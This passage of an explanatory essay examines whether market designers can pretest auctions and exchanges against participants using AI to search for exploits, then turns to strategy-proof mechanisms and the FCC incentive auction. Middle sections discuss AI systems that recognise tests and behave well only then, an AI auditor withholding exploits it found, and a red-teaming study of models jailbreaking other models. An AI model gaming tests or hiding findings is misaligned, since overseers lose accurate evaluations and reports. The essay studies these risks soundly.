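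The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen more steadily than scores on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026. A designer who watched only the index could have been unprepared for the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested AI models on tasks closer to exploit search. It found that simulated revenue from their attacks on smart contracts had roughly doubled every 1.3 months over a year, counting only contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. But revenue depends on how much money the vulnerable contracts held as well as on skill, and Anthropic tested its newest model on a smaller set of contracts, so the doubling time is a poor guide to how fast p rises. In OpenAI's own results on two security tests, listed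 by the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 100 per cent on one, up from 78.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4 per cent on the other, up from 30.3.

Participants soon get much of this ability from open-weight models, which anybody can download and run and no AI company can withdraw. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. The lag varies by task and is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap almost twofold. Even a lag of eight months is short for a market meant to run for years.

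### What favours the designer

The designer knows all the rules and the code that implements them. Ana, for example, could find the rounding fault in her auction by reading the code. This knowledge could raise the designer's p far above that of a participant who can only submit bids and watch what happens. The designer can also rewind her simulator, hold the rivals' strategies fixed and run thousands of copies. A participant who experiments in the live market pays for each failure and may reveal what it is trying.

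Both advantages shrink if the code is public. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) points out that anyone can copy a published contract and stress-test it offline. Keeping the code secret would preserve the designer's lead but also stop honest outsiders from reporting faults. The designer's simulator may also leave out something that participants can use. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench*, for example, says that its test of AI agents on smart contracts replays transactions one after another and so excludes exploits that depend on precise timing.

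The race model assumes that the designer removes each exploit she finds. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents using 541 real attacks on smart contracts. The best agents scored 43.7 per cent at exploiting the flaws, 37.5 per cent at detecting them and 23.4 per cent at repairing them. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the three tasks have different scoring rules and the repair task covered only contracts whose code the owner can change. Still, an agent that can find a fault may be unable to fix it.

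A regulator or large exchange might get a new model before the public does, but how much this helps depends on how long the head start lasts. When OpenAI announced Astra, it gave the model to some organisations first, but said in *GPT-6 Astra* that all paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it over the following days. A few days is enough to rerun an existing pretest, but probably not to write one, or to redesign an auction if the model finds a serious problem.

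The designer can also pay outsiders to search for her by offering a bounty, which is a reward for reporting an exploit. Outsiders have different tools and private knowledge, so they should be less likely to miss the same exploits as her own agents. But the bounty has to compete with what they could earn by using the exploit. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025) estimates that AI-assisted search becomes profitable for attackers when an exploit is worth $6,000, but for defenders only at $60,000. One would expect this tenfold gap if a defender received a tenth of what an attacker could steal. The designer, however, compares the cost of searching with everything a failure would cost her, which may exceed the amount stolen.

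A staged launch limits the stakes at first and raises them as the market proves sound. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* describes staged launches with capped deposits as a standard safety measure in blockchain finance. Participants' attempts during the first stage become part of the test. If they make 100,000 attempts while the cap is low, they have about a 63 per cent chance of finding an exploit that each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of finding. If they use it at once, the designer learns of it while losses are still small.

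A participant who finds an exploit while a staged launch caps how much she can take may wait to use it until the cap rises. Suppose she could take $10,000 now or $1 million later. If the delay doesn't matter to her, she expects to make more by waiting whenever she thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the exploit will still work. A staged launch is therefore best at exposing exploits that many participants find independently, since each has reason to fear that another will act first. A bounty can make waiting less attractive, but in this example it would have to exceed $500,000 to persuade a participant who thinks the exploit has an even chance of lasting.

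Finally, the designer chooses the game, so she can simplify it by allowing fewer types of bid, shortening the auction or removing a rarely used option. The Hex results suggest that small cuts can greatly reduce the computing needed, although a simpler market may serve honest participants less well.

### Testing with the participants' own AI

The obvious response to better models is to use them in the pretest. If the designer and the participants have the same model, p should be about equal for both, and they should share most of their blind spots.

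There is good evidence that a tester with a much weaker model would miss many problems. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 language models and had them try to persuade other models to give harmful answers. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with up to 25 attempts per request, and measured general capability by scores on a standard knowledge exam. On their median fitted curve, an attacker scoring 62 per cent on the exam succeeds with about 68 per cent of requests against a target scoring 40 per cent, 31 per cent against a target with the same score, and 9 per cent against a target scoring 80 per cent.

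Attacks succeeded less often against stronger targets, but this result applies only when the designer is testing an AI trader, because market rules don't grow more capable. More relevant to testing rules, the attackers' average success over a fixed set of targets rose almost linearly with their exam scores. The exam is an imperfect measure of search power, though. Attack success correlated better with the social science questions than with the scientific and technical ones, perhaps because these attacks rely on persuasion, which would help little against a clearing algorithm. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that a weak model with special training might attack better than its score predicts.

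A designer and a participant can use the same model and still have different search power. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra at its low reasoning setting scored 17.5 per cent with the standard software and 98.0 per cent with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. A designer using the standard software would badly underestimate a participant using the software that preserved reasoning.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests will stop being informative if AI systems can recognise them and adapt. Systems can do this without being conscious or having desires. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. When researchers penalised simulated organisms for replicating quickly, the organisms evolved to replicate slowly only during the checks.

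Their worked model concerns a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it sees no insecure code, uses the assistant 10,000 times. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would write insecure code if it could get away with it. What a clean result is worth depends on how such an assistant behaves:

- If it writes insecure code at random 1 per cent of the time, a clean result reduces the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.
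- If it can always recognise a test, it passes every time and the odds stay even.
- If it cannot tell tests from real use and gains nothing by behaving well, its best policy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, so a clean result still leaves a 27 per cent chance that it is misaligned. An assistant that passes goes on to write insecure code about ten times.
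- If real tasks often contain unmistakable signs that they are real, it may do best to behave well whenever it is unsure. It then never fails a test, and adding more tests makes no difference.

The last case is difficult for market designers because some features of a live market are hard to fake. An AI trader could compare the prices it sees with the day's news to tell whether the market is real. A firm that lends its trading software for a pretest may also have a financial reason to make the software behave harmlessly there, whatever the AI itself would do.

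Kovařík and colleagues say that some people are speculating about future methods when they expect that companies will always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or that researchers will detect deception by examining a model's internals. Kovařík and colleagues also consider the evidence far from conclusive for others' view that testing will fail against sufficiently capable systems however carefully people design the tests.

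A designer who uses AI to look for exploits doesn't need to trust it when it reports a profitable deviation, because she can run the deviation in the simulator and see whether it makes money. But if the AI reports nothing, she cannot tell whether it found nothing, refused to search or withheld what it found. Such strategic behaviour lowers the detection rate in the odds formula. She could look for it by planting exploits and running the same model both as an auditor asked to report exploits and as a trader told to make money, then comparing how many it reports as an auditor with how many it uses as a trader. But a model that recognised both runs as tests could hold back in both.

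### How close to parity

Designers have a more realistic chance of matching participants' search than the race model's opening example suggests, at least at launch. The agent with the best exploit results in Huang and colleagues' test cost $2.39 per case. At that price, a million attempts would cost about $2.4 million, a tiny fraction of what Canada's 2023 spectrum auction raised but too much for a small platform. Participants' attempts probably also overlap heavily, especially if most participants use the same few models with similar instructions.

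A designer has more trouble matching participants' search power in markets that stay open. Participants get new models every few months, and a pretest that found no exploits with older models is weak evidence that newer ones will find none. The designer can rerun the pretest whenever a stronger model appears, which costs far less than building the pretest did. Participants' private knowledge is harder to match, although a bounty may get them to disclose some of it.

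A well-funded designer can plausibly match participants' search power for a single auction if the rules are fixed early and knowledge of the participants' own businesses matters little. For a continuous market, the designer would have to test repeatedly to keep up, and could still easily fall behind.

To find out how close her search comes to the participants', a designer would have to test it against their likely tools on the same hidden set of planted exploits. The ratio of success rates per attempt would show how many runs she needs to match them. She would also have to measure overlap, because two searches that each find half of the exploits may find the same half or opposite halves. If her agents find 12 exploits in the real rules, an outside team finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, a standard estimate from ecology gives a total of 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, which leaves four that neither found.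 The estimate is too low if the two teams tend to miss the same exploits. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show how quickly a pretest goes out of date.

The designer also needs to estimate what many more attempts would find. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for doing this with AI models. (This is Erik Jones, not the Jones of the Hex study.) They estimated the probability that each test question would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then used the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate to the worst question in a larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

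A market tester could similarly run an agent many times from each of several hundred starting points and record how often it finds a profit. However, the method assumes that later users ask the same kinds of question as the testers and do not adapt, as participants looking for profit will. It also needs some successes or near misses to extrapolate from. The rounding fault in Ana's auction produces none, because a bid just outside the window earns exactly as much as a truthful one.

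## Rules under which no amount of search pays

A designer who can't match participants' search power may be able to choose rules under which it doesn't help them to misreport. A mechanism is strategy-proof if truthful reporting is at least as good for a participant as any other report, whatever the others do. For every participant i, every true value, every false report and every combination of reports by the others,

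u_i(truth, others) ≥ u_i(false report, others)

A pretest measures regret against particular strategies of the other participants. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, truthful reporting has zero regret whatever strategies the others use. A short proof can establish this, but there are too many combinations of bids to check one at a time.

### The second-price auction, case by case

Ana values the item at $40. Her payoff depends on her own bid and the highest rival bid, which can be below, equal to or above $40.

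- If the highest rival bid is below $40, say $30, a truthful bid wins at $30 and gains her $10. Any other bid above $30 wins at the same price, and a bid of $30 or less can only tie or lose.
- If the highest rival bid is above $40, say $45, a truthful bid loses and gains nothing. To win, she would have to pay $45 for something worth $40 to her.
- If the highest rival bid is exactly $40, winning costs what the item is worth, so every bid gains nothing.

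Nisan proves in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that the same argument works for any other value and any rival bids. Li describes the tempting mistake of bidding $50 to win more often. The higher bid changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $40 and $50, and Ana would then lose money by winning.

### A menu that the participant cannot change

*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) explains strategy-proofness in terms of a menu. The other participants' reports determine which outcomes are on a participant's menu, and the mechanism gives her whichever of them her own report ranks highest. Her report can't change the menu, so telling the truth gets her the outcome on it that she likes best. If Ben bids $30 and Cleo bids $20, Ana's menu is the item for $30 or nothing for $0.

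Every strategy-proof mechanism works this way, as Nisan also proves. If two reports could get Ana the same outcome at different prices, she would sometimes gain by sending the one with the lower price. If the mechanism gave her anything other than the best choice on her menu, she would gain by sending a report that led to it.

The designer can therefore check, without running any bids, whether the price of an outcome ever depends on the participant's own report. In Ana's auction it does, because of the rounding fault. She pays $30 if she bids $40, but only $25 after the credit if she bids $37.25. A designer who looked for every place where the code uses the winning bid to calculate the payment would find the fault, even if only a narrow range of bids triggered it.

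Menus also apply to markets without money. In the standard version of the algorithm behind the American medical match, applicants propose to hospitals in order of preference, and each hospital holds on to the best applicant so far. This description makes it hard to see why applicants should be truthful. Gonczarowski and colleagues show that running the algorithm without an applicant, and with the hospitals proposing, determines her menu. If each hospital has one place, her menu is every hospital that prefers her to the applicant it got in that run.

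According to Li, the clearinghouse that wrongly advertised truthful reporting as safe used the version in which hospitals propose. The modern version also has to place couples, which slightly weakens the guarantee. In computational experiments, an applicant's chance of being able to profit from a false ranking was about 1 in 10,000. That is reassuring for a typical applicant, but it doesn't rule out profitable false rankings, as a proof would.

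### Threshold prices

If a participant can only win or lose, her menu contains just one price for winning. If losers pay nothing, such a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it meets two conditions. The allocation must be monotone, meaning that raising a winning bid never makes it lose. The winner must also pay the threshold price, the level her bid had to exceed to win. Roger Myerson published this result in 1981, and lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026) call it Myerson's lemma.

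The first-price auction is monotone but charges the wrong price. When Ana bids $40 against Ben's $30, her threshold is $30 but she pays $40. Other rules fail because they are not monotone. For example, an auctioneer might discard any bid more than twice the next highest, assuming it is a typing error. Against a rival bid of $30, a bid of $55 would then win and a bid of $70 would lose. No price can fix this, because a bidder with a value of $55 would want to win only if the price were at most $55, while a bidder with a value of $70 would be content to lose only if the price were at least $70.

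### Why search power drops out

None of these proofs depends on a participant's computing power, her beliefs or what she knows about the others. Even if Ana saw every rival bid before submitting her own, she could not do better than bid $40, and neither could a superhuman bidder with the same value.

A simulation of misreports therefore adds nothing to the proof. If it finds a profitable misreport, the cause must be sampling noise or a difference between the code and the rules in the proof. The simulation may still be worth running to check the code.

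Search power can still help a bidder work out what the item is worth to her. William Vickrey, who proposed the second-price auction in 1961, thought it would let bidders concentrate on this task, "at a considerable saving in mental strain" (quoted in Li). Bidders may also gain by colluding or bidding under several names, because strategy-proofness covers only one participant making one report.

### The VCG mechanism

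The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to several items. It chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss that her presence causes the others. Suppose an auctioneer is selling two licences, East and West, and the bidders report these values:

| | East only | West only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $0 | $0 | $40 |
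| Ben | $25 | $10 | $30 |
| Cleo | $0 | $20 | $20 |

The best allocation gives East to Ben, who values it at $25, and West to Cleo, who values it at $20, for a total of $45. Without Ben, the others could have had $40 by giving both licences to Ana. With him they get $20, so he pays the $20 difference. Without Cleo, the others could also have had $40. With her they get $25, so she pays $15.

Ben's menu is East for $20, West for $40, both for $40, or nothing for $0. His best choice is East, which gains him $5. Ben cannot lower any of these prices with a false report, because they depend only on what Ana and Cleo reported.

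The general proof takes one line of algebra. A participant's payoff is

own value − (others' best total without her − others' total with her)

In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, a bidder's payoff equals her true value for the chosen allocation plus the other bidders' reported values, minus an amount that her report cannot affect. The mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, so if she reports truthfully, it maximises her payoff. The proof assumes that the auctioneer finds the best allocation exactly, and it can fail if the auctioneer only approximates it.

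### When truth is best only on average

Many mechanisms have a weaker property, Bayesian incentive compatibility. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, defines it by requiring the same inequality to hold only on average over the others' possible values. That average assumes that the others report truthfully and that everyone has the right beliefs about how likely each value is.

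Suppose an auctioneer asks three bidders for their values and enters two-thirds of each reported value as a bid in a first-price auction. With values spread evenly between $0 and $60, as in the earlier first-price example, truthful reporting is the best response, on average, to truthful rivals. It earns Ana the same $5.93 as before, which is also her average gain in a second-price auction. If she finds out the rival bids in advance, the two auctions are no longer equivalent:

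| Ana's average gain | First-price auction with automatic bids | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| She knows only the range of values | $5.93 | $5.93 |
| She also knows the rival bids | $13.33 | $5.93 |

In the first-price auction, the higher of the two rival bids averages $26.67. If Ana always knew that bid, she could report a value just high enough to beat it and gain $13.33 on average.

Better knowledge of the market can also be enough to make a false report profitable. Suppose the rivals' values actually lie between $0 and $30, and only Ana knows this. If she reports her true value of $40, she pays $26.67 and gains $13.33. If she reports $30, she still wins and gains $20. A pretest that drew values from the designer's assumed range would miss this opportunity, even if it calculated regret perfectly.

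Economists have nevertheless used the Bayesian approach far more widely. Nisan notes that they usually consider strategy-proofness too strict a requirement.

### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee need not cost the seller anything. In the three-bidder example, both auctions raise $30 on average. This follows from the revenue equivalence theorem. Under certain assumptions, mechanisms raise the same average revenue if they produce the same allocation and charge the same to a bidder with the lowest possible value. One assumption is that bidders care only about their average gain. If they dislike risk, a first-price auction raises more.

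A seller can also raise revenue while keeping the auction strategy-proof. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $60, a minimum price of $30 raises average revenue in a second-price auction from $20 to $25, but the item goes unsold a quarter of the time.

With several items, VCG revenue can be very low. Suppose Ana would pay $40 for the East and West licences together, and Ben would pay $45 for East alone. Ben wins and pays $40. If Cleo joins and offers $45 for West, she and Ben both win and pay nothing, because neither one's presence makes the other bidders worse off. The extra bidder has cut revenue from $40 to zero. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) lists low revenue and this effect of extra bidders among the weaknesses of VCG. These problems can arise only when some bidder doesn't treat the items as substitutes. Ana doesn't, because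 each licence is worthless to her without the other.

#### Voting

In some settings, almost no rule is strategy-proof. Under the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule uses no money or randomness, lets voters rank the alternatives in any order, and allows at least three alternatives to win, it is strategy-proof only if one voter decides the outcome. Under plurality voting, for example, a voter whose favourite cannot win may do better to vote for her second choice.

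One proposed defence is to use voting rules under which a profitable false vote is hard to compute. The results supporting this defence concern the hardest cases, and a voter may face an easy one. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proves that, when every ranking is equally likely, a random false vote by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners.

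Later researchers extended this to four or more alternatives for rules that treat all alternatives alike. However, with ten voters and four alternatives, the success rate their formula guarantees is less than one in 10^33. The true rate could be far higher, so the theorem is little help in judging how easy it would be to manipulate a particular election of that size.

Designers can escape the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem by using payments, as VCG does, or by working where preferences are restricted. The standard medical match can be strategy-proof for applicants because each cares only about which job she gets.

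#### Trade between a buyer and a seller

Payments don't solve the problem when both sides of a trade have private information. Suppose a seller values an item at $20 and a buyer values it at $30. Under VCG, the buyer pays $20 and the seller receives $30. Each gains $10, but the trade creates only $10 in total, so someone else has to contribute the other $10.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem is general. If the two values are private and independent, and either side might have the higher one, no mechanism with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy can ensure that every worthwhile trade happens. The theorem requires only Bayesian incentive compatibility, so giving up full strategy-proofness doesn't help. It also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a trader. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives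 natural examples in which efficient trade is possible without this assumption.

A designer who insists on strategy-proofness can post a fixed price and let each side accept or refuse. If the buyer's and seller's values are both spread evenly between $0 and $60, a price of $30 yields an average gain from trade of $7.50, out of a possible $10. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that a fixed price can achieve at least half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. More elaborate rules may not help. Čopič and Ponsatí (2015), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, prove that for risk-neutral traders, the best mechanisms that are robust to what traders know give the same payoffs as posted prices chosen at random.

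#### Larger markets

*Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility holds even with fixed prices when the buyer and seller can trade several units or several kinds of goods. *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (Jackson and Barbera, 1995) proves that when a finite number of people exchange goods, strategy-proof rules allow trade only in a finite number of proportions set in advance. The standard competitive market, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand, is not strategy-proof.

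Many useful markets therefore cannot fully provide the guarantee, including exchanges whose prices must follow supply and demand. A designer may still be able to protect one side. Li describes a trade in which the buyer and seller each submit an offer and, if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the seller's price. The buyer cannot do better than offering her true value, but the seller gains from knowing more about the buyer. A pretest of individual misreports under these rules would need to search only the seller's strategies.

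## When a participant can out-compute the designer's own algorithm

The proof that VCG is strategy-proof assumes that the auctioneer finds the best allocation. This can be infeasible in a sale of many items because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A natural shortcut is to use a fast approximate algorithm and calculate VCG payments from its results. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, show that the resulting mechanism is usually not strategy-proof. A bidder with a better search algorithm than the auctioneer's may profit from a false bid.

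### A greedy rule and a profitable lie

Suppose Ana offers $10 for items A and B together, Ben values A at $8, and Cleo values B at $7. The best allocation gives A to Ben and B to Cleo, for a total of $15. But the auctioneer uses a greedy rule, which accepts the highest bid first and then any others that still fit, so Ana gets both items, for a total of $10.

If Ben bids $11 instead, the rule serves him first, turns Ana away because A is taken, and gives B to Cleo. Without Ben, the others would have received $10 in value. With him, they receive only Cleo's $7, so he pays the $3 difference and gains $5. If the auctioneer had found the best allocation, a truthful bid of $8 would have won Ben the same item at the same price.

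Truthful bidding is even worse for Ana. Without her, the greedy rule would have given the others items worth $15 to them, and with her they get nothing. She therefore pays $15 for items worth $10 to her, and would have done better not to bid.

As with exact VCG, Ben's payoff is the total value of the chosen allocation, counting his true value and the others' reported values, minus $10, an amount his report cannot affect. He gets 10 − 10 = 0 if he bids truthfully and 15 − 10 = 5 if he bids $11. Lying therefore helps him only if it leads the algorithm to an allocation with a higher total. If Cleo valued B at $1, bidding $11 would produce a total of $9, and Ben would lose $1. To lie profitably, he has to predict the other bids and find a better allocation than the auctioneer's algorithm does, which takes search power.

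### Which algorithms keep truthful bidding safe

Some approximate algorithms keep VCG truthful. For example, the auctioneer could consider only allocations that give both items to one bidder, and always choose the best of these. Ana would win and pay $8. Nobody could gain by lying, because this is an ordinary VCG auction with fewer possible outcomes.

Nisan and Ronen prove that, leaving aside ties, if bidders may have any values for any bundles, VCG payments make truthful bidding best for every bidder only when the algorithm always chooses the best allocation from a fixed list. Suppose the algorithm sometimes chooses a worse allocation than one it would choose for other reports. If the bidders one by one exaggerate how much they want their shares of the better allocation, the algorithm eventually switches to it. The bidder whose exaggeration causes the switch gains by it, so truthful bidding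 was not always best for her.

Unless the fixed list contains every allocation, the auctioneer will sometimes withhold an item from the only bidder who wants it. In the example, if Ana stayed away, Ben would get both items and Cleo would get nothing, although only Cleo has any use for B. Nisan and Ronen call such a mechanism unreasonable. They expect most natural algorithms, including greedy ones, to avoid this fault, which means those algorithms are not truthful with VCG payments.

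They find a similar result when a buyer wants to minimise costs, for example by choosing which privately owned network links to use for a broadcast. A truthful mechanism with VCG payments then either finds the cheapest solution every time or, for some costs, does arbitrarily badly. They leave open whether the auction result still holds if bidders' values have an upper limit or the algorithm uses randomness.

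### Letting participants improve the allocation

Since a participant gains from lying only when the lie improves the allocation, Nisan and Ronen propose giving participants an honest way to improve it. In their second-chance mechanism, each participant submits her values and an optional appeal function, a short program that takes everyone's reports and returns altered reports for the algorithm to try. The auctioneer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each altered set, then chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the original reports.

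Ben can now report his true $8 and submit an appeal in which he asks the auctioneer to try his bid at $11. She adopts the resulting allocation if it is better and otherwise ignores the appeal.

| Ben's gain | Bids $8 | Bids $11 | Bids $8 and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo values B at $7 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| Cleo values B at $1 | $0 | −$1 | $0 |

Another version ensures that truthful participants like Ana never lose money. The auctioneer also runs the algorithm with each bidder left out in turn and considers the resulting allocations. In this example, the run without Ana finds the $15 allocation without any appeal.

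Truthful reporting is still not fully strategy-proof, because there may be better lies that nobody has put into an appeal. Nisan and Ronen therefore use a weaker standard. An action is feasibly dominant if, when choosing it, the participant knows of no situation in which another action would earn her more. It is feasibly truthful if it also reports her true values. In the terms used earlier for pretests, truthful reporting has zero regret over the deviations she knows about but may have positive regret over all deviations.

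Any participant who has studied only the auctioneer's algorithm provably has a feasibly truthful action if the time limit on appeals is long enough to run the method she would use to find a useful lie. She puts that method into her appeal. The auctioneer then considers every allocation the lie could have produced and judges them by her true values.

#### When participants' abilities grow

A strategy can stop being feasibly dominant when somebody makes a discovery. Nisan and Ronen illustrate feasible dominance with a chess match in which each player submits a program. In a similar Go match, submitting KataGo might have been feasibly dominant before researchers found the ring attack. Afterwards, anyone who had read about the attack knew of an opponent against which a human novice would do better than KataGo.

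The second-chance mechanism can handle some growth in participants' ability, because a participant who gets better at finding allocations can write a better appeal. With no time limit, an appeal that always finds the best allocation would be a dominant strategy. Extra search power then raises the total value of the allocation.

The auctioneer runs every participant's appeal, so the computing time she needs grows with both the number of participants and the time limit on each appeal. A hundred participants with a limit of one minute each could need 100 minutes of computing. If participants also consider the appeals others might submit, the time limit that Nisan and Ronen's proof requires grows roughly with the square of the time participants spend searching. Nisan and Ronen suggest letting participants buy more computing time.

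Knowledge of other participants' appeals is harder to deal with. Someone who can predict other participants' appeals may find a false report that makes those appeals work better, and her own appeal cannot always achieve the same effect. Nisan and Ronen did not know whether participants would have this knowledge in practice. It seems more likely if most participants ask the same few AI systems to write their appeals, since anyone could ask those systems for typical examples. The mechanism was also untested when they published it, so there was no evidence that participants would be truthful.

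### Prices that only fall

For some bidders, the designer can keep a crude algorithm and change the payments instead. Ana, Ben and Cleo are single-minded, meaning each wants only one particular item or bundle. The greedy rule is monotone, so threshold prices make it strategy-proof for them. Ben would have to bid more than $10 to win and would then pay $10 for something worth $8 to him, so he has no reason to lie. The allocation is still worth only $10 instead of $15.

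*Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2020) studies an auction format in which bidders can see that truthful bidding is their best strategy without understanding the algorithm that sets the prices. In a descending clock auction, a buyer makes each seller an offer and then lowers some of the offers round by round. A seller whose offer falls may accept the new price or leave for good. When the offers stop falling, the buyer pays each remaining seller the last price she accepted.

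A truthful seller stays while the price is at least her value and leaves once it is lower, so she never loses money. If she leaves earlier, she gets nothing. If she stays longer, she can only sell at a loss or leave later with nothing, because her price never goes back up. This holds however the buyer decides which prices to lower, even if the buyer uses a bad algorithm or the seller has a much better one. Milgrom and Segal also show that no group of sellers can make every member strictly better off by deviating together.

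Suppose a regulator wants to clear spectrum and has one channel left for three television stations in a row. The two outer stations can share the channel, but the middle one interferes with both. The outer stations are worth $6 million and $1 million to their owners, and the middle one is worth $10 million. The regulator offers the middle station twice as much as each outer one, because it interferes with twice as many stations.

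When the offers to the outer stations fall just below $6 million, the first outer station leaves the auction and takes the channel. The middle station no longer fits, so the regulator freezes its price at about $12 million and buys it. The second outer station can share the channel, so its price keeps falling until that station leaves at $1 million.

This allocation is poor because the regulator has taken a station worth $10 million off the air when she could have removed the two outer stations, worth $7 million together. Even so, the first outer station was right to leave. If it had stayed until the middle station left, it would have sold for about $5 million, less than its value. An exact VCG auction would have bought the two outer stations, but it would have cost more, paying $9 million for the first and $4 million for the second.

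If the regulator's software also fails to find that the outer stations can share a channel, she freezes the second outer station's price at about $6 million and buys that station as well. This raises her bill from $12 million to $18 million, even though she did not need the station. The station's owner benefits, but got that price by bidding truthfully.

### The US incentive auction

The Federal Communications Commission used this format in its 2016–17 incentive auction to buy broadcast rights from television stations. It paid 175 broadcasters about $10 billion and sold the cleared spectrum, mostly to mobile carriers, for $19.8 billion. A 2012 law guaranteed a channel, though not necessarily the same one, to every station that stayed on the air. The Commission therefore had to fit the remaining stations into fewer channels without causing interference.

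VCG was impractical because each price is the difference between two very large totals. Milgrom and Segal calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1 per cent error in one total would change a station's price by 20 times the average station's value.

The clock auction required solving only a simpler problem, though it was still NP-complete. Before lowering a station's price, the Commission's software checked whether that station could fit in the remaining channels alongside the stations that had already left the auction. The auction required about 75,000 of these checks, each limited to about a minute. If the software ran out of time, the Commission treated the answer as no and froze the station's price.

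#### Building the solver

*Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* describes how a team built the solver, SATFC. They turned each check into a logic puzzle with a yes-or-no variable for every pairing of a station with a channel. They tried 20 existing puzzle solvers and chose two that they could adjust in many ways. An automatic search over 191 settings then produced eight versions with different strengths, which ran in parallel.

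Because each check in the auction added one station to a set that already fitted, the team's solver could start from the previous arrangement and first try moving only the new station's neighbours. It also stored earlier answers. Any smaller set within a set that fits will also fit, and any larger set containing a set that does not fit will also fail, so the solver could use one stored answer to settle a huge number of later checks.

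The team tested SATFC on 10,000 checks that could not be solved simply by finding the new station a free channel. It solved 96 per cent of them within a minute. The best existing solver solved 80 per cent with its standard settings, and all 20 existing solvers running together solved 82 per cent.

#### What a weak solver costs

To measure the effect on the auction, the team simulated 20 national auctions with each of three solvers: SATFC, an existing solver called picoSAT, and a greedy solver that never moved a station it had already placed.

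| Solver | Checks solved | Payments to stations, relative to SATFC | Value of stations taken off the air, relative to SATFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATFC | 99.9% | 1 | 1 |
| picoSAT | 99.8% | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Greedy | 98.0% | 3.55 | 2.85 |

The greedy solver failed on only 2 per cent of checks, yet it raised payments by about $5.1 billion. Each failure freezes a price that could have kept falling, and may force the Commission to buy a station it could have left on the air.

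Nobody could calculate the best national allocation for comparison. In simulations of 218 stations around New York, the stations that the clock auction with SATFC took off the air had a total value on average 4.8 per cent above the minimum. The auction paid 24 per cent less than VCG would have. In similar simulations by Milgrom and Segal, VCG took more than 90 days of processor time on average, while the clock auction took an hour and a half.

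The researchers had a stake in these results, since Milgrom and Segal advised the Commission on the design and their consulting team helped fund SATFC, but the solver and the simulator are public. The size of the benefit also depends on assumptions about what stations are worth. In *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives*, Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2024) revisited the question with a more detailed simulator and two models of station values. They found that the best off-the-shelf solver could have raised both average payments and the value lost by more than 20 per cent.

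All these simulations assume truthful bidding, so they are not evidence for it. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* that theory was enough to show that stations still have an incentive to bid truthfully when the solver fails, but the effect of those failures on cost and efficiency was harder to work out. SATFC's developers tuned it on problems from the Commission's own simulations, which covered a narrow range of participation. If the real auction produced problems unlike these, the Commission may have paid too much, but a single-minded station could not have gained by bidding untruthfully.

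#### Stations with more than two choices

The guarantee did not cover two groups of bidders in the real auction. Some stations were not single-minded, because they had a third option besides staying or leaving, which was to accept a smaller payment and move to a less desirable channel in the VHF band. Owners of several stations could gain by withholding some of them from the auction.

Newman and colleagues estimate that leaving out the VHF option could have raised payments by 20 to 30 per cent and lowered efficiency by 5 to 10 per cent. But they assumed that stations would choose whichever option looked best at current prices, because nobody knows the equilibrium strategy when stations have this choice. A station with a better solver than the Commission's might have predicted when its price would freeze and used that prediction to decide whether and when to switch bands.

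## Computed bounds that cover untried strategies

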